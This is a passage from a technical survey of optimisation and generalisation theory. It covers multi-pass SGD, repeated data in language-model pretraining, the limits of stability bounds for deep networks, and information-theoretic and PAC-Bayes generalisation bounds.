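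Both results concern the last model, and averaging the models removes much of the difference. According to *Statistical Optimality of Stochastic Gradient Descent on Hard Learning Problems* (Pillaud-Vivien, Rudi and Bach, 2018), the averaged model from one pass has an excess risk of order σ²d/n plus a term for the starting distance, with no factor of κ. In the example above, one averaged pass with a step size of 0.2 would reach about 0.0014, close to the result of ten passes without averaging.

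### When one averaged pass is still too slow

Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues study least-squares problems where averaging is not enough. They describe each problem with two numbers, α and r. The curvature of the m-th direction falls like m^(−α), and r measures how little the best model relies on the flat directions. If r is below 1/2, the best model may be infinitely far from the starting point, in which case the one-pass guarantee RL/√n gives no finite bound.

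For example, suppose we fit a function that jumps from −1 to 1 halfway along an interval, using waves as features. The wave with m oscillations is scaled by 1/m, so its curvature is 1/m². Fitting the jump requires a weight of about the same size on every wave, so the weight vector has infinite norm. With the step size that Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues use, one pass over 1,000 examples is enough to learn waves of up to about nine oscillations, and learning waves with twice as many oscillations takes four times as many steps.

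They call a problem hard if r is below (α − 1)/(2α). Under a further condition on the features, SGD reaches the optimal rate on hard problems if the number of passes grows like

n^((α − 1 − 2rα)/(2rα + 1)).   (38)

For α = 3 and r = 1/6, √n passes give an excess risk of order 1/√n, compared with n^(−1/3) for one pass. If the constants are 1 and there are 1,000 examples, the excess risk is about 0.03 after 32 passes and 0.1 after one. The steps are too large for the usual stability argument to cover these runs, so the proof instead compares SGD with gradient descent on the whole training set.

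In experiments on artificial data, with n between 100 and 1,000, the best number of steps grew at the predicted rate, and taking more steps than that raised the test error. On easy problems, one pass was enough. For linear regression on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the estimates were α = 1.7 and r = 0.18, with r slightly below the threshold of 0.21, and the best number of passes increased with the number of examples.

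Yan and colleagues also analyse a case without label noise, where learning is limited by features missing from the sample. Each example contains one feature, and feature i has frequency i^(−(a−b)) and curvature i^(−a). After k passes over n examples, SGD has learned roughly the first (kn)^(1/a) features, but the sample contains only about the first n^(1/(a−b)). Extra passes help until SGD has learned the features in the sample, which takes about n^(b/(a−b)) passes. For a = 4.5 and b = 1, that is about 14 passes for 10,000 examples and 52 for a million. In a simulation with these values, the fitted exponent was 0.279, compared with the predicted 2/7 = 0.286.

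### Learning something new from an old example

Kale, Sekhari and Sridharan (2021) constructed a problem on which one pass over n examples has an excess risk of at least order 1/√n, while k passes reach order 1/√(nk). Ignoring constants, 100 passes over 10,000 examples reduce the excess risk from 0.01 to 0.001. Each example has k independent parts, and a control parameter that grows with every step determines which part affects the gradient, so each pass uses a new part. The construction is artificial, and the loss is convex only on average over examples.

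A more natural version of the effect occurs in multi-index models, where the label depends on the input only through a few hidden directions. Suppose the input's component along one hidden direction is a standard normal variable z, and the label is y = z³ − 3z. Since y and z are uncorrelated, SGD's first steps get almost no information about the direction. But y is above 2 only when z is above 2, so a non-linear function of the label reveals the direction. When SGD visits an example again, the model already depends on that example's label, so the new gradient depends on the label non-linearly.

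Fan and Wang (2026), in *High-Dimensional Learning Dynamics of Multi-Pass Stochastic Gradient Descent in Multi-Index Models*, derive the exact behaviour of SGD over a fixed number of passes when the number of examples and the input dimension grow in proportion. Their equations track each example's random visits as jumps in a Poisson process, the standard model of randomly timed events. They confirm earlier findings that reusing data can reveal the hidden directions with a number of examples proportional to the dimension in cases where one pass needs more. This depends on the "generative exponent", which allows for a transformation of the label, whereas one-pass learning depends on the "information exponent". In their simulations, SGD and gradient descent with tiny steps reached different local minima of the training loss, with different test performance.

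### Repeating text in language models

Most early large language models were trained with one pass over their text. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with up to 8.7 billion parameters to measure how much repeating data hurts performance. They compared runs with the same number of training steps, so repeated tokens (words or word fragments) replaced new ones. At the largest size, a model trained for four passes over 44 billion tokens had a validation loss only 0.5% higher than one trained for a single pass over 178 billion.

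They summarised their results with a formula for the amount of fresh data that k passes over U tokens are worth:

U · [1 + 15(1 − e^(−(k−1)/15))].   (39)

By this formula, four passes are worth 3.7U, no number of passes is worth more than 16U, and another pass never hurts. But in some of their runs, such as one with 44 passes, the loss rose midway through training. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pre-training under infinite compute* that the fit left out most of the runs that overfitted.

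The formula also gives the same result for every dataset size. Yan and colleagues tested this by training a model with about 0.3 billion parameters for 100 passes on datasets of 0.2 to 2 billion tokens. For roughly the first five passes, repeated text was about as good as fresh text. The reuse rate fell below 75% of the number of passes after about four passes on the smallest dataset and six on the largest.

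Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, distinguish whether a repeated token is as good as a fresh one from whether another pass is better than stopping. On models with 23 to 361 million parameters, a token in the second pass was worth 0.87 to 1.02 of a fresh one. The average value of repeated tokens fell to half that of a fresh one after four to five passes when training used up to 20 tokens per parameter (counting repeats), and after about ten passes at 300 tokens per parameter.

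They then trained models of eight sizes on the same billion tokens. The five largest, from 127 million to 2 billion parameters, reached their lowest test loss after 15.3, 7.9, 5.8, 4.1 and 3.6 passes respectively, so larger models overfitted sooner. For the three smallest, test loss did not clearly rise within 64 passes. When the dataset grew in proportion to the model, the best number of passes stayed between 3.7 and 4.4 on web text. This agrees with Yan and colleagues, who kept the model fixed, so each larger dataset gave it more data per parameter.

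Stronger weight decay delays the point at which extra passes start to raise validation loss. With 200 million tokens, Kim and colleagues found that too many passes raised validation loss, and that a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million even with a tuned number of passes. They then raised weight decay to as much as 30 times its usual value of 0.1. With this change, the best runs used 8 to 16 passes, and larger models were again better. Chai and Xiong used no weight decay, so the turning points they report may be too early for other training recipes.

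The rise in loss can be large on very small datasets. In *Benefit and Cost of Random-Token Replacement under Repeated Data* (2026), two models trained on 7.4 million tokens of Korean web text had their lowest validation loss after about five passes. By the 32nd pass, the loss had risen from about 4.9 to 7.7 nats (a nat is 1.44 bits). Replacing some tokens at random reduced the rise to 2.0 nats for the larger model and 1.6 for the smaller.

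| Study | Unique tokens | Parameters | Passes at lowest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Benefit and Cost of Random-Token Replacement under Repeated Data* | 7.4 million | 336 million | 4.7 |
| Kim and colleagues, tuned weight decay | 200 million | 300 million | 16 |
| Kim and colleagues, tuned weight decay | 200 million | 1.4 billion | 8 |
| Chai and Xiong, no weight decay | 1 billion | 127 million | 15.3 |
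| Chai and Xiong, no weight decay | 1 billion | 2 billion | 3.6 |

Chai and Xiong fit the best number of passes as 4.5 times roughly the square root of unique tokens per parameter. The formula gives less than one pass for the first row, so it does not extend to such small datasets.

The kind of text and the way it repeats matter too. Code is more predictable than prose, and Chai and Xiong's models overfitted it sooner. When Chai and Xiong replayed each block of text several times in a row instead of once per pass, the test loss rose by up to 0.46 bits per byte. The gap between the loss on seen and unseen text almost disappeared, so this is another case of a poor model with a small generalisation gap. In *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026), 10% of the training tokens were repeats, and an intermediate number of repeats did the most harm. In the largest model, the worst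 setting was equivalent to losing about a third of the computation.

### Choosing the number of passes with held-out data

Engineers rarely know the quantities in these formulas, so they rely on held-out examples instead. SGD never trains on these examples, so every model it produces is independent of them, however many passes it makes.

Kale and colleagues analyse a simple procedure that trains on half of the data, saves the averaged model after each pass, and keeps the one with the lowest loss on the other half. The chosen model's test loss exceeds that of one pass over half the data by at most order 1/√n, up to logarithmic factors, and on their constructed problem it is much lower. Halving the data raises the one-pass bound by a factor of √2, but engineers usually hold out much less.

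As with the stability bounds, covering many models at once adds little to the margin of error. With 10,000 held-out examples and losses between 0 and 1, the margin at 95% confidence is 0.014 for one model and about 0.02 for 100 models simultaneously, provided they were trained without those examples.

The lowest held-out loss is still an optimistic estimate of the chosen model's test loss. Suppose 100 models all have a true error rate of 20%, and their errors on 1,000 held-out examples are independent. The lowest measured error rate will be about 17%. The bias is smaller for models from successive passes because they make similar mistakes.

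Reusing a held-out set is riskier when earlier results influence later models. Suppose the labels are coin tosses and we test 101 random classifiers on 1,000 held-out examples. We reverse the answers of any classifier that scores below 50%, then combine all 101 by majority vote. The combination will score about 60% on the held-out set but still only 50% on new examples. A long series of small tuning decisions can have a similar, though usually weaker, effect. A separate test set that plays no part in any decision avoids this problem. Chai and Xiong, for instance, chose their repeat counts on separate development sets and removed training passages that also appeared in the test sets.

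Stopping a single run early is also slightly different from planning a shorter run, because most schedules reduce the step size towards the planned end. A model saved after four passes of a 16-pass run has not had the small final steps of a four-pass run. Chai and Xiong warn that such intermediate models can give the wrong ranking, and they train each length separately.

Fine-tuning is the further training of a language model on examples of a task. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes fine-tuning pipelines that use two passes, as for the model Olmo 3, or five, often without testing the number of passes on its own.

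## Do stability bounds describe real deep networks?

Stability bounds correctly predict some trends in real networks, such as a larger generalisation gap with larger steps. But ordinary training violates the bounds' assumptions, and the values they give for whole networks are usually vacuous.

### The 2016 experiments

Hardt and colleagues tested their theory by running the comparison used in its proofs. They replaced one random example in a training set, then trained the same network on both sets with the same random seed. Every 100 updates they measured the distance between the two networks' weights, layer by layer, and after every pass through the data they recorded the training and test errors.

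| Data | Network | Training |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small images | Three convolutional layers | Constant step size, no weight decay, dropout or altered copies of images |
| MNIST, handwritten digits | Two convolutional layers | Batches of 60, best test error after about five passes |
| ImageNet, a large set of photographs | AlexNet | Dropout, regularisation and altered copies of images |
| Penn Treebank, 929,000 words of training text | LSTM (a recurrent network) with two layers of 200 units | Batches of 20, no dropout |

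Halving the step size roughly halved the gap between training and test error. The pattern was clearest on CIFAR-10, and it held for both classification error and the loss used in training. Formula (24), 2L²ηk, is also proportional to the step size η, but it applies to convex losses, and a network's loss is not convex.

The distance between the two networks grew sublinearly with the number of steps. For non-convex losses with a constant step size, the theory allows exponential growth, and Hardt and colleagues concluded that their bounds were pessimistic. The distance and the generalisation gap also tended to rise together, which the theory does not guarantee.

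On ImageNet, the networks moved apart much faster when the replaced example came at the start of each pass than when it came at the end. This fits the burn-in argument, in which a difference does less damage if it enters late. Network size affected the gap much less than step size did, which also agrees with the bounds, since they contain step sizes but no parameter count.

These experiments support the view that SGD with small steps depends only weakly on any one training example, but they don't show that small steps lead to lower test error. After the same number of passes, a run with smaller steps has usually fitted the training set less closely, so the gap between its training and test error may be small because it has learned less. The experiments also replaced random examples instead of the worst possible ones, so they are better evidence for stability on average than for uniform stability.

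### Changing one weight instead of one example

Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, ran a related test on ResNet-20, a 20-layer network, using CIFAR-10. They trained two copies with identical data and random choices, but slightly changed the weights of one copy. Changing a single weight at the start was enough to send them to different solutions. The researchers inferred this from a high barrier in training loss in the middle of the straight line between the two final networks.

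The same small changes caused much lower barriers when made even 0.5% of the way through training. After the halfway point, only changes of about 10% of the initial weight scale produced a barrier. As in 2016, the distance between the networks did not grow exponentially. Reordering the hidden units to match the two networks did not remove the barrier, so the networks probably differed in more than the order of their units.

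Training may still be stable in the sense of (13), because for SGD, uniform stability compares losses averaged over the random choices. The proofs follow two runs with the same random choices because that makes the distance between them easy to bound. If replacing an example sends a run to a different but equally good solution, the two runs end far apart, but the average loss over many random seeds may hardly change. The distance between paired runs can therefore make an algorithm look much less stable than it is.

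Some results also do not match the theory for individual techniques. Weight decay lowers the bounds of Hardt and colleagues, but Kwok and colleagues found that networks trained with it were more sensitive to changes in their weights. Using larger batches and increasing the step size more slowly at the start of training made the networks less sensitive.

### Step sizes, slopes and curvature

The non-convex bound (28) requires step sizes that shrink at least as fast as c/t. The 2016 experiments on CIFAR-10 used constant steps, so the theorem doesn't cover them. Ma and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with steps of order 1/t and of order 1/√t. The network trained with 1/√t steps learned faster and had better test accuracy.

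The bounds also require a single constant L that limits the slope of the loss everywhere, and most networks have no such constant. ReLU units, for example, output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. In a three-layer ReLU network without normalisation or bias terms, doubling all the weights multiplies the output by 8 and its gradient with respect to the weights by 4. Larger weights can therefore make the slope arbitrarily steep, unless something confines them to a bounded set.

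The smoothness assumption also fails for ReLU networks, because the slope of a ReLU unit jumps at zero and so the loss isn't β-smooth for any β. A smooth unit such as tanh removes the jump, but the curvature of the loss still generally grows with the weights.

Estimating L and β from the region that SGD visits turns the bound from a guarantee into an approximation. *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker, 2026) did this on a toy problem with two half-moon-shaped classes of points. Its numerical version of Kuzborskij and Lampert's data-dependent bound consistently fell below the actual generalisation gap, which a valid upper bound can't do.

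### The edge of stability

The convex bound requires a step size of at most 2/β, and research on the "edge of stability" shows that ordinary training tends to violate conditions of this kind. In that research, "stability" refers to whether gradient descent settles down or oscillates ever more widely on one fixed training set, not to how much the result changes when one example is replaced.

As in the earlier comparison of two runs, a step on the loss ½aw², which has curvature a, gives

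w_{t+1} = (1 − ηa) w_t.   (40)

With curvature a = 20 and step size η = 0.09, each step multiplies w by −0.8, so w changes sign but shrinks. With η = 0.11 the factor is −1.2, and w grows in size without limit. The steps shrink w only when a is below 2/η. With many parameters, the same limit applies to the largest curvature in any direction, which researchers call the sharpness.

In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) trained networks by gradient descent on the whole training set and tracked their sharpness. The sharpness rose until it reached 2/η, then stayed at or just above that value. One small network, trained on 5,000 images with η = 0.01, reached a sharpness of 200. The weights then began to swing increasingly widely, and about 215 steps later the training loss jumped. Under (40), the swings should have grown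 without limit, but the loss soon started to fall again, with frequent short rises along the way.

Cutting the step size keeps the sharpness below the stability threshold of 2/η only temporarily. When Cohen and colleagues reduced η from 2/200 to 2/300 mid-run, the sharpness rose again until it reached the new threshold. Avoiding the threshold altogether takes extremely small steps. For VGG, a standard image network, the sharpness rose from about 6 to 2,228 when they followed the training path with very small steps. Staying below the threshold would require η < 0.0009 and at least 16,622 steps, whereas the network finished training in 329 steps with η = 0.16.

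At the edge of stability, the smoothness constant β is at least 2/η, so the worst-case factor 1 + ηβ from the non-convex analysis is at least 3 per step, or about 3.5 billion after 20 steps. Real runs move apart far more slowly, and one possible reason comes from (40). If the loss curves upward with curvature 2/η, a step multiplies the difference between two runs by −1, which reverses its direction without changing its size. The difference would triple only if the loss curved downward equally strongly. β limits the strength of the curvature but not its sign, so the bound has to assume the worse case.

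Cohen and colleagues found that the sharpness doesn't always settle at a fixed value when SGD uses small batches. *Edge of Stochastic Stability* (Andreyev and Beneventano, 2024) identifies a different quantity that does, called batch sharpness. This is the curvature of the loss on a single batch, measured in the direction of that batch's gradient and averaged over batches. In the paper's experiments on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of house-number images, batch sharpness rose to about 2/η and stayed there whatever the batch size. The sharpness on the whole training set settled at a lower value, especially with small batches.

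*SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026) confirms the main finding for batches of 100, 500 and 2,000 with η = 0.01, for which the threshold is 200. Batch sharpness stayed near the threshold for all three batch sizes, at about 183 for the smallest. SGD therefore also tends to operate where the assumption η ≤ 2/β is at best borderline. The β in the stability proofs has to hold for every example and every setting of the weights, so it can be much larger than the measured sharpness.

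These findings show that the proofs don't apply, but not whether the generalisation gap is large or small. Cohen and colleagues explicitly make no claim that sharpness is connected to generalisation.

### Random labels

An experiment with random labels challenges uniform stability even where every assumption holds. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Chiyuan Zhang, Hardt, Recht and colleagues replaced the labels of standard image datasets with random ones. Standard networks fitted the random labels almost perfectly with the same architecture, optimiser and optimiser settings as for the true labels, but their test error was no better than chance.

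| Labels of CIFAR-10 | Training error | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| True | low | low |
| Random | low | about 90%, as for random guessing among ten classes |

Uniform stability takes the worst case over all training sets, including those with random labels. A given network and training schedule therefore have a single value of γ, which applies to both rows of the table. By (16), γ is at least as large as the expected gap for any data distribution. For random labels the gap is about 0.9, so γ for classification error is at least about 0.9. Any valid upper bound on γ must be at least that large, however well the network does on the true labels.

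The argument depends on how long training lasts. If a schedule stops before the network has memorised the random labels, γ only has to be at least the gap at that point. Suppose that after 20 passes a network still gets 70% of its random training labels wrong, compared with 90% on new images. Then γ must be at least 0.2, and a bound of 0.3 would still be possible. "Train faster, generalise better" describes this kind of case. In practice there is little room to stop that early, because Zhang and colleagues found that random labels lengthened training only by a small constant factor.

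The experiment also rules out the explanation that the networks generalise because they can represent only simple rules. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) points out that such networks would have a high training error on random labels. Weight decay and similar techniques can't be the whole explanation either, because Zhang and colleagues found that these techniques can improve generalisation but are neither necessary nor sufficient for a small generalisation gap.

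### Stability that depends on the data

The usual reply is to use data-dependent or on-average stability, neither of which takes the worst case over training sets. The data-dependent version that Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker use still takes the worst case over the replacement example and the test example, while on-average stability averages over those too.

On the half-moon problem, the test point whose loss could change the most lay far from the data. Uniform stability takes the worst case over all points, so it includes this one even though the network would never be tested on it, whereas on-average stability gives it almost no weight.

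On-average stability can also distinguish true labels from random ones. By (16), the average effect of replacing an example equals the expected gap, so it is about 0.9 for random labels and much smaller for true ones. But this only restates the gap, so to explain why the gap is small for true labels, we need to bound the average effect using something we can measure without knowing the test error.

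The training losses during the run are one quantity that could make a stability bound larger for random labels than for real ones. Lei and Ying's bounds depend on these losses, which stay high for longer on random labels because the network takes longer to fit them. But the proof that replacing one training example changes the weights only slightly requires convexity, and the losses of deep networks are not convex.

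Kuzborskij and Lampert's bound uses the loss and curvature at the starting point. A network with random initial weights does about equally badly on true and random labels, so its starting loss can't explain why it generalises after training on true labels but not after training on random ones.

### Does faster training mean better test results?

Hardt and colleagues concluded from their bounds that engineers should try to minimise training time, since this should reduce the generalisation gap as well as the cost of training. They also suggested choosing the model that reaches a low training loss most quickly. The theorems don't prove that this advice works, because they only give an upper bound on the gap. This bound grows with training time, but a run with a large upper bound can still have a small gap.

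Large batches are a good test. Suppose each step averages the gradients of b examples. The replaced example is in the batch with probability b/n, and then it changes the step by at most 2ηL/b. The expected effect per step is therefore at most

(b/n) · (2ηL/b) = 2ηL/n,   (41)

exactly as in (22). The batch size cancels, so the bound for smooth, convex losses depends on the number of updates and not on the number of examples that SGD processes. In one pass, batches of 4,096 give 32 times fewer updates than batches of 128. With the same step size, the large-batch run has a bound 32 times smaller.

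Large-batch training often gave worse test results than small-batch training after the same number of passes over the data. In *Train longer, generalize better* (2017), Hoffer, Hubara and Soudry call this difference the "generalization gap". They attributed it to the small number of updates in large-batch training and found that they could remove it by training for more updates. The stability bound grows with the number of updates, so it is larger for these longer runs even though their test results were better.

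A run with a larger gap can still have a lower test error, so the findings on step size are compatible, although they also seem to conflict. In the 2016 experiments, larger steps gave a larger gap. Andreyev and Beneventano cite earlier work in which large initial step sizes often improved test performance, although they slowed the initial fall in training loss.

Grokking is a more extreme case. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small networks on half of the possible equations from arithmetic tables, such as division modulo 97. In one run, the network learned the training equations almost perfectly within 1,000 steps, but its accuracy on the others stayed low until about 100,000 steps and reached nearly 100% only after close to a million steps.

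A bound that only grows with training time can't describe this fall in the generalisation gap. At 10,000 steps, the gap was almost as large as it could be, so a valid bound on the expected gap had to be near 1. A million steps later the gap had nearly vanished, but the bound would still be near 1.

Longer training does sometimes do harm, as with the language models in the last section that were trained too many times on the same small dataset. Kwok and colleagues found another possible harm when they took versions of BERT, a language model, from different points in its original training and fine-tuned them on new tasks. On two of the tasks, the version with two million steps of training was more sensitive to small changes in its weights, and less accurate on test data, than those with 20,000 or 200,000 steps. They saw a similar loss of stability in OLMo, a larger language model, on maths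 problems, but in small image models longer training had the opposite effect. They suspect overfitting to the original training data, but did not test this.

Training time alone therefore doesn't predict test performance. The stability bounds are most relevant to short runs, where the number of steps is not much larger than the number of examples. *Sufficient Conditions for Stability of Minimum-Norm Interpolating Deep ReLU Networks* (2026) notes that for longer runs, the bounds for deep networks are typically vacuous.

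### Homogeneous networks

Several researchers have tried to build stability bounds that suit networks better. One of them is the result of Ma and colleagues for homogeneous networks, in which only the direction of the weights affects the predicted class. Suppose the output scales with the H-th power of the weights. In their construction, H is the number of layers without normalisation, and it must be larger than 2. A step of size η then changes the direction as much as a step of size

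η · ‖w‖^(H−2)   (42)

would if the weights had length 1. If the weights shrink like 1/√t during training, a step of order t^((H−4)/2) therefore acts like a step of order 1/t.

For H = 3, this gives the steps of order 1/√t mentioned earlier. For H = 4 the permitted steps are constant, and for H = 5 they can grow. The theorem shows that some schedules of this size are safe, but not that all of them are.

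The weights shrink because of the loss function, which is zero for a correct prediction and equals the size of the output for a wrong one. The network can lower this loss by making all its outputs smaller. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, larger outputs lower the loss once the predictions are right, so the weights tend to grow. Ma and colleagues extend the theorem to some other losses that meet extra conditions.

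Ma and colleagues do not calculate their bound for a trained network, but they give a toy example with two parameters and a loss between 1 and about 2.8. With the example's constants and the most favourable value of the remaining constant, the theorem gives a gap of at most 0.88 after one pass over 50,000 data points. After ten passes the bound is 8.2, which is vacuous. The loss is the same on every data point, so the true gap is zero.

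The theorem allows several passes, but for the gap to vanish as n grows, the number of passes must grow more slowly than n^(1/m), where m depends on the loss and its curvature. In the toy example m is about 34, so n^(1/m) barely grows, from 1.4 for 50,000 examples to 1.5 for a million.

### Stochastic Gauss–Newton

Gauss–Newton methods rescale each step with an estimate of the loss's curvature, which they build from the derivatives of the network's outputs. Cayci (2025), in *Non-Asymptotic Optimization and Generalization Bounds for Stochastic Gauss–Newton in Overparameterized Models*, proves a stability bound for a version that uses random batches. In the best case, when the curvature estimate grows steadily in every direction, the bound after k steps is of order

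k/n + √k/m^(1/4),   (43)

where m is now the number of units in each layer. Wider networks have better bounds, unlike in theories that penalise every extra parameter. A damping term, which keeps the steps from becoming too large, also makes the method more stable. But too much damping stops it from reaching a low training loss.

The network has to be extremely wide for this bound to be useful. For 50,000 examples and 500 steps, the first term is 0.01. Ignoring constants, the second term falls below 0.1 only if each layer has more than 2.5 billion units. The bound also assumes that the network's derivatives on different training examples are sufficiently distinct, which is known to hold if the width is at least of order n² log n, or about 27 billion units. Layers in real networks usually have hundreds or thousands of units.

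Cayci's theorem also requires smooth units such as tanh and weights that stay close to their starting values. Very wide networks can train this way, but Cohen and colleagues found that sharpness rises less as networks become wider. The networks in the theorem therefore lack some of the behaviour that makes ordinary networks hard to analyse.

### Ignoring the training path

*Sufficient Conditions for Stability of Minimum-Norm Interpolating Deep ReLU Networks* avoids the dependence on training time by studying only the final network, taken to be the one with the smallest weights that fits the training data perfectly. It examines when replacing one training example would leave this network nearly unchanged. The hypothesis is that stability begins in the early layers and persists through the later ones, where the weight matrices tend to have low rank, meaning that they pass on only a few independent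 combinations of their inputs. Applying such a result to SGD would also require showing that SGD finds a network of this kind.

### Computing a bound for one training run

Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker calculate stability directly instead of deriving it from L and β. Their software tracks a range for each weight during training rather than a single value. These ranges contain every network that training could have produced with up to k of the examples replaced. The software then calculates how much the loss on held-out examples could vary within those ranges.

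This measures stability around one training set, but a bound on the expected gap has to cover all the training sets that D might have produced. The method therefore considers every possible training set and multiplies the stability measured around each by e^(−d/√n), where d is the number of examples in which that set differs from the real one. The largest of these discounted values, multiplied by a correction for chance, bounds the expected gap. The correction is about 3.9 at 95% confidence.

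The discount also avoids the random-label argument. Randomising the labels of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images changes about 45,000 of them, so the discount factor for such a set is about 10^(−87). The training sets that carry weight are mainly those that differ from the real one in a few hundred examples.

The method requires no assumption about convexity or smoothness, only that the calculated ranges stay finite. Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker report bounds that are orders of magnitude tighter than other valid ones, and one of their smallest tests used a small network on MNIST. But to be safe, the calculated ranges have to be wider than the true ones, and they widen with every layer and training step, so the bounds become looser for deeper networks and longer runs. Larger batches and stricter gradient clipping keep them tighter. The guarantee covers the average gap over training sets, not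 the gap of a particular trained network.

For larger models, the bound on the gap between training and test performance covers only the final classifier. One experiment used language models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families to turn tweets into lists of numbers, then trained a classifier on those numbers to detect hate speech. The language models stayed fixed, so there is still no useful stability bound on how such a model generalises from its own training data.

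## Do other generalisation bounds explain deep networks better?

Some other generalisation bounds are non-vacuous for real networks, which stability bounds rarely are, but they don't yet explain why ordinary training works. These bounds measure how strongly the trained model depends on the whole training set, and they fail badly on some simple problems where stability bounds succeed.

### Information about the training set

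A model can overfit its training set S only if it depends on S. Xu and Raginsky (2017), in *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms*, used this idea to derive a generalisation bound, extending earlier work by Russo and Zou on choosing from a finite number of models. The bound uses the mutual information I(S; ŵ), which measures how much information the trained model ŵ contains about S.

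The definition uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(P‖Q) = E_P[ln(P/Q)], which is zero if the distributions P and Q are the same. Let P be the distribution of pairs (S, ŵ) in which ŵ comes from training on S, and let Q be the distribution of pairs in which ŵ is independent of S because it comes from training on another sample. Then I(S; ŵ) = KL(P‖Q), measured in nats.

The proof starts from an inequality that holds for any function g:

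E_P[g] ≤ KL(P‖Q) + ln E_Q[e^g].   (44)

Set g = λ(F(ŵ) − F_S(ŵ)) for some positive number λ. The left-hand side is then λ times the expected generalisation gap. On the right, ŵ is independent of S, so F_S(ŵ) is an average of n independent losses with mean F(ŵ). If the losses lie between 0 and 1, an inequality of Hoeffding's limits the last term to λ²/(8n). Dividing by λ shows that the expected gap is at most I/λ + λ/(8n), and the best choice of λ makes this √(I/(2n)). More generally, if the loss of any fixed model varies no more widely than a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, then

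|E[generalisation gap]| ≤ √(2σ² · I(S; ŵ)/n).   (45)

For losses between 0 and 1, σ is 1/2.

If a learner picks one of 1,000 models, its choice contains at most ln 1,000 = 6.9 nats of information about the training data. With 10,000 examples, its expected generalisation gap is then at most 0.019, however many passes it makes over them. The amount of information also depends on the data distribution and can be larger for random labels than for true ones, so the random-label argument against uniform stability doesn't apply to this bound.

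Xu and Raginsky also describe algorithms that limit the information. The Gibbs algorithm picks a model at random, with probability proportional to e^(−βF_S(w)) times a weight chosen in advance, so a lower training loss makes a model more likely to be picked. Its expected gap is at most β/(2n), or 0.005 for β = 100 and 10,000 examples. A larger β fits the training set more closely but weakens the guarantee.

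### Conditional mutual information

Mutual information can be infinite even for harmless algorithms. For example, the average of real-valued data can have infinitely many digits, which can give an infinite amount of information about the data. Steinke and Zakynthinou (2020), in *Reasoning About Generalization via Conditional Mutual Information*, avoid this by measuring only how well one can recognise the training examples. They consider n pairs of independent examples and use a fair coin toss to select one example from each pair for training. The conditional mutual information (CMI) is how much information the trained model gives about the n tosses to someone who can see all 2n examples.

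Each toss is worth one bit, or 0.69 nats, so the CMI is never more than n bits. For losses between 0 and 1,

|E[generalisation gap]| ≤ √(2 · CMI/n).   (46)

Suppose a model reveals 100 of its 10,000 training examples and nothing about the others. Its CMI is 100 bits, or 69 nats, and (46) gives a bound of 0.12. If the training loss is zero, a second inequality limits the expected population risk to 3 · CMI/n, which is 0.021. A model that reveals its whole training set has a CMI of n bits, and (46) gives a vacuous bound of 1.18.

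### Noisy SGD

Adding random noise to every step limits how much SGD can reveal. Researchers call this method stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). Suppose each step adds independent normal noise with standard deviation s to each of the d parameters. The information in the final model is at most the sum, over all steps, of what each step adds to the earlier ones. If the gradient has length at most L, one step adds at most

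(d/2) · ln(1 + η²L²/(ds²)) ≤ η²L²/(2s²),   (47)

the standard limit on sending a signal through normal noise. Over k passes there are kn steps. For losses between 0 and 1, (45) then limits the gap to ηL√k/(2s). As in the stability bound for smooth, convex losses, n cancels, but this bound grows with √k instead of k and doesn't require a convex loss.

The drawback is the amount of noise required. With ηL = 0.01 and s = 0.1, the bound is 0.05 after one pass and 0.5 after 100. But in a network with a million parameters, the noise in each step has a length of about 100, which is 10,000 times the longest possible gradient step, so the network would learn nothing.

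More refined bounds use the gradients that occur during training. *Limitations of Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Gradient Descent Methods* (Haghifam, Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues, 2022) reports that such bounds are non-vacuous for SGLD on modern image benchmarks. They don't apply directly to ordinary SGD. Neu and colleagues bounded its generalisation gap by comparing it with a noisy copy, but their bound was weaker than the best possible.

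### PAC-Bayes bounds

PAC-Bayes bounds, which McAllester introduced in the late 1990s, cover a random choice of model. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct".) Before seeing the data, we choose a distribution P over models, called the prior. After training, we choose another distribution Q, called the posterior, which may depend on the data in any way. For losses between 0 and 1, one version states that with probability at least 1 − δ, for every Q at once,

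E_{w∼Q}[F(w) − F_S(w)] ≤ √((3 · KL(Q‖P) + 9)/n) + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).   (48)

This version comes from *Online-to-PAC Conversions* (Lugosi and Neu, 2023). If P is the average of Q over all training sets, the expected KL(Q‖P) equals the mutual information in (45).

For a neural network, a common choice is to let P be normal noise around the initial weights and Q the same noise around the trained weights. If training moves the weights by a distance r and the noise has standard deviation s, the divergence is r²/(2s²). Take r = 10, 50,000 training examples and δ = 0.05:

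| Noise s | KL(Q‖P) | Margin from (48) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5,000 | 0.55 |
| 0.3 | 556 | 0.19 |

We add this margin to the noisy network's training error. More noise lowers the margin but usually raises that error, so the bound is best when the weights can move a little without changing the training loss much. If the noisy network has no training error, another of Lugosi and Neu's inequalities lowers the second margin from 0.19 to 4(KL + ln(1/δ))/n = 0.045.

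### Regret in an imagined game

Lugosi and Neu derive these bounds from regret, although not the regret of the training algorithm. They use the imagined game described earlier for dependent data, but without the delay. In round t, a player who knows D chooses a distribution over models before seeing z_t, and then pays the average cost under that distribution. The cost of a model w is

c_t(w) = f(w; z_t) − F(w).   (49)

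The comparator is the trained model ŵ, which may come from many passes over the data. Its total cost is n · (F_S(ŵ) − F(ŵ)), or −n times the generalisation gap. Subtracting this from the player's total cost gives the regret, so

generalisation gap = Regret_n(ŵ)/n − (the player's average cost).   (50)

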